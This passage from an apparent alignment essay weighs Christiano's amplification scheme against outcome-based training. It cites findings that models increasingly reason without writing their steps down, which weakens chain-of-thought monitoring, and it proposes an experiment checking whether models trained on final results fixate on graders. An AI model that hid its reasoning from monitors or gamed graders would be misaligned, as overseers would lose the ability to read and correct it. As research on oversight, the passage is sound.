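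Changing the rewards wouldn't be enough to prevent this. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. A developer who gave up outcome-based training entirely would still start from a base model with that ability. The finding is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling, because it suggests that text prediction alone teaches models to solve some problems internally.

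A model that reasons without writing down its steps does not necessarily have hidden aims. People do most of their thinking that way, and Christiano's scheme still relies on trust in Anna. But that trust is based on what people know about her, while the case for trusting a distilled model rested partly on being able to read how it and its copies reach their answers.

### The system that nobody has built

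No developer has announced a frontier model trained by amplification without outcome-based training. The nearest examples each lack something essential. Zhang and colleagues trained a small recursive model to copy the work of a much larger model, rather than that of a tree of trusted workers. The million-move Hanoi solution used short-lived workers and needed no reward for the final result, but people supplied the strategy. The Navier–Stokes agents had to find their own strategy, but used a model whose training OpenAI hasn't described.

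The success of ordinary reasoning models therefore doesn't count as a failure of amplification, but it is still relevant evidence. Developers had the money, talent and several years to try Christiano's method at full scale. They chose outcome-based training because it worked well and was easy to apply wherever a program could check the answer. Their choice is stronger evidence that amplification is less competitive, as Hubinger guessed, than that it can't work.

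A fair test would train two copies of one base model with the same computing budget. Developers would train one copy on final results. They would train the other only to copy the answers of trees built from its own earlier versions. People would judge how well those trees split up their questions, but would never reward a split for how the answer turned out. Researchers would then test both copies on research problems that neither had seen in training, including some that no program can check. If the second copy stopped improving at the level of the people who had guided it, premise 2 would look much stronger. If it kept improving, researchers could run the contrastive test on both copies to find out whether training without rewards for final results had also prevented the focus on graders.
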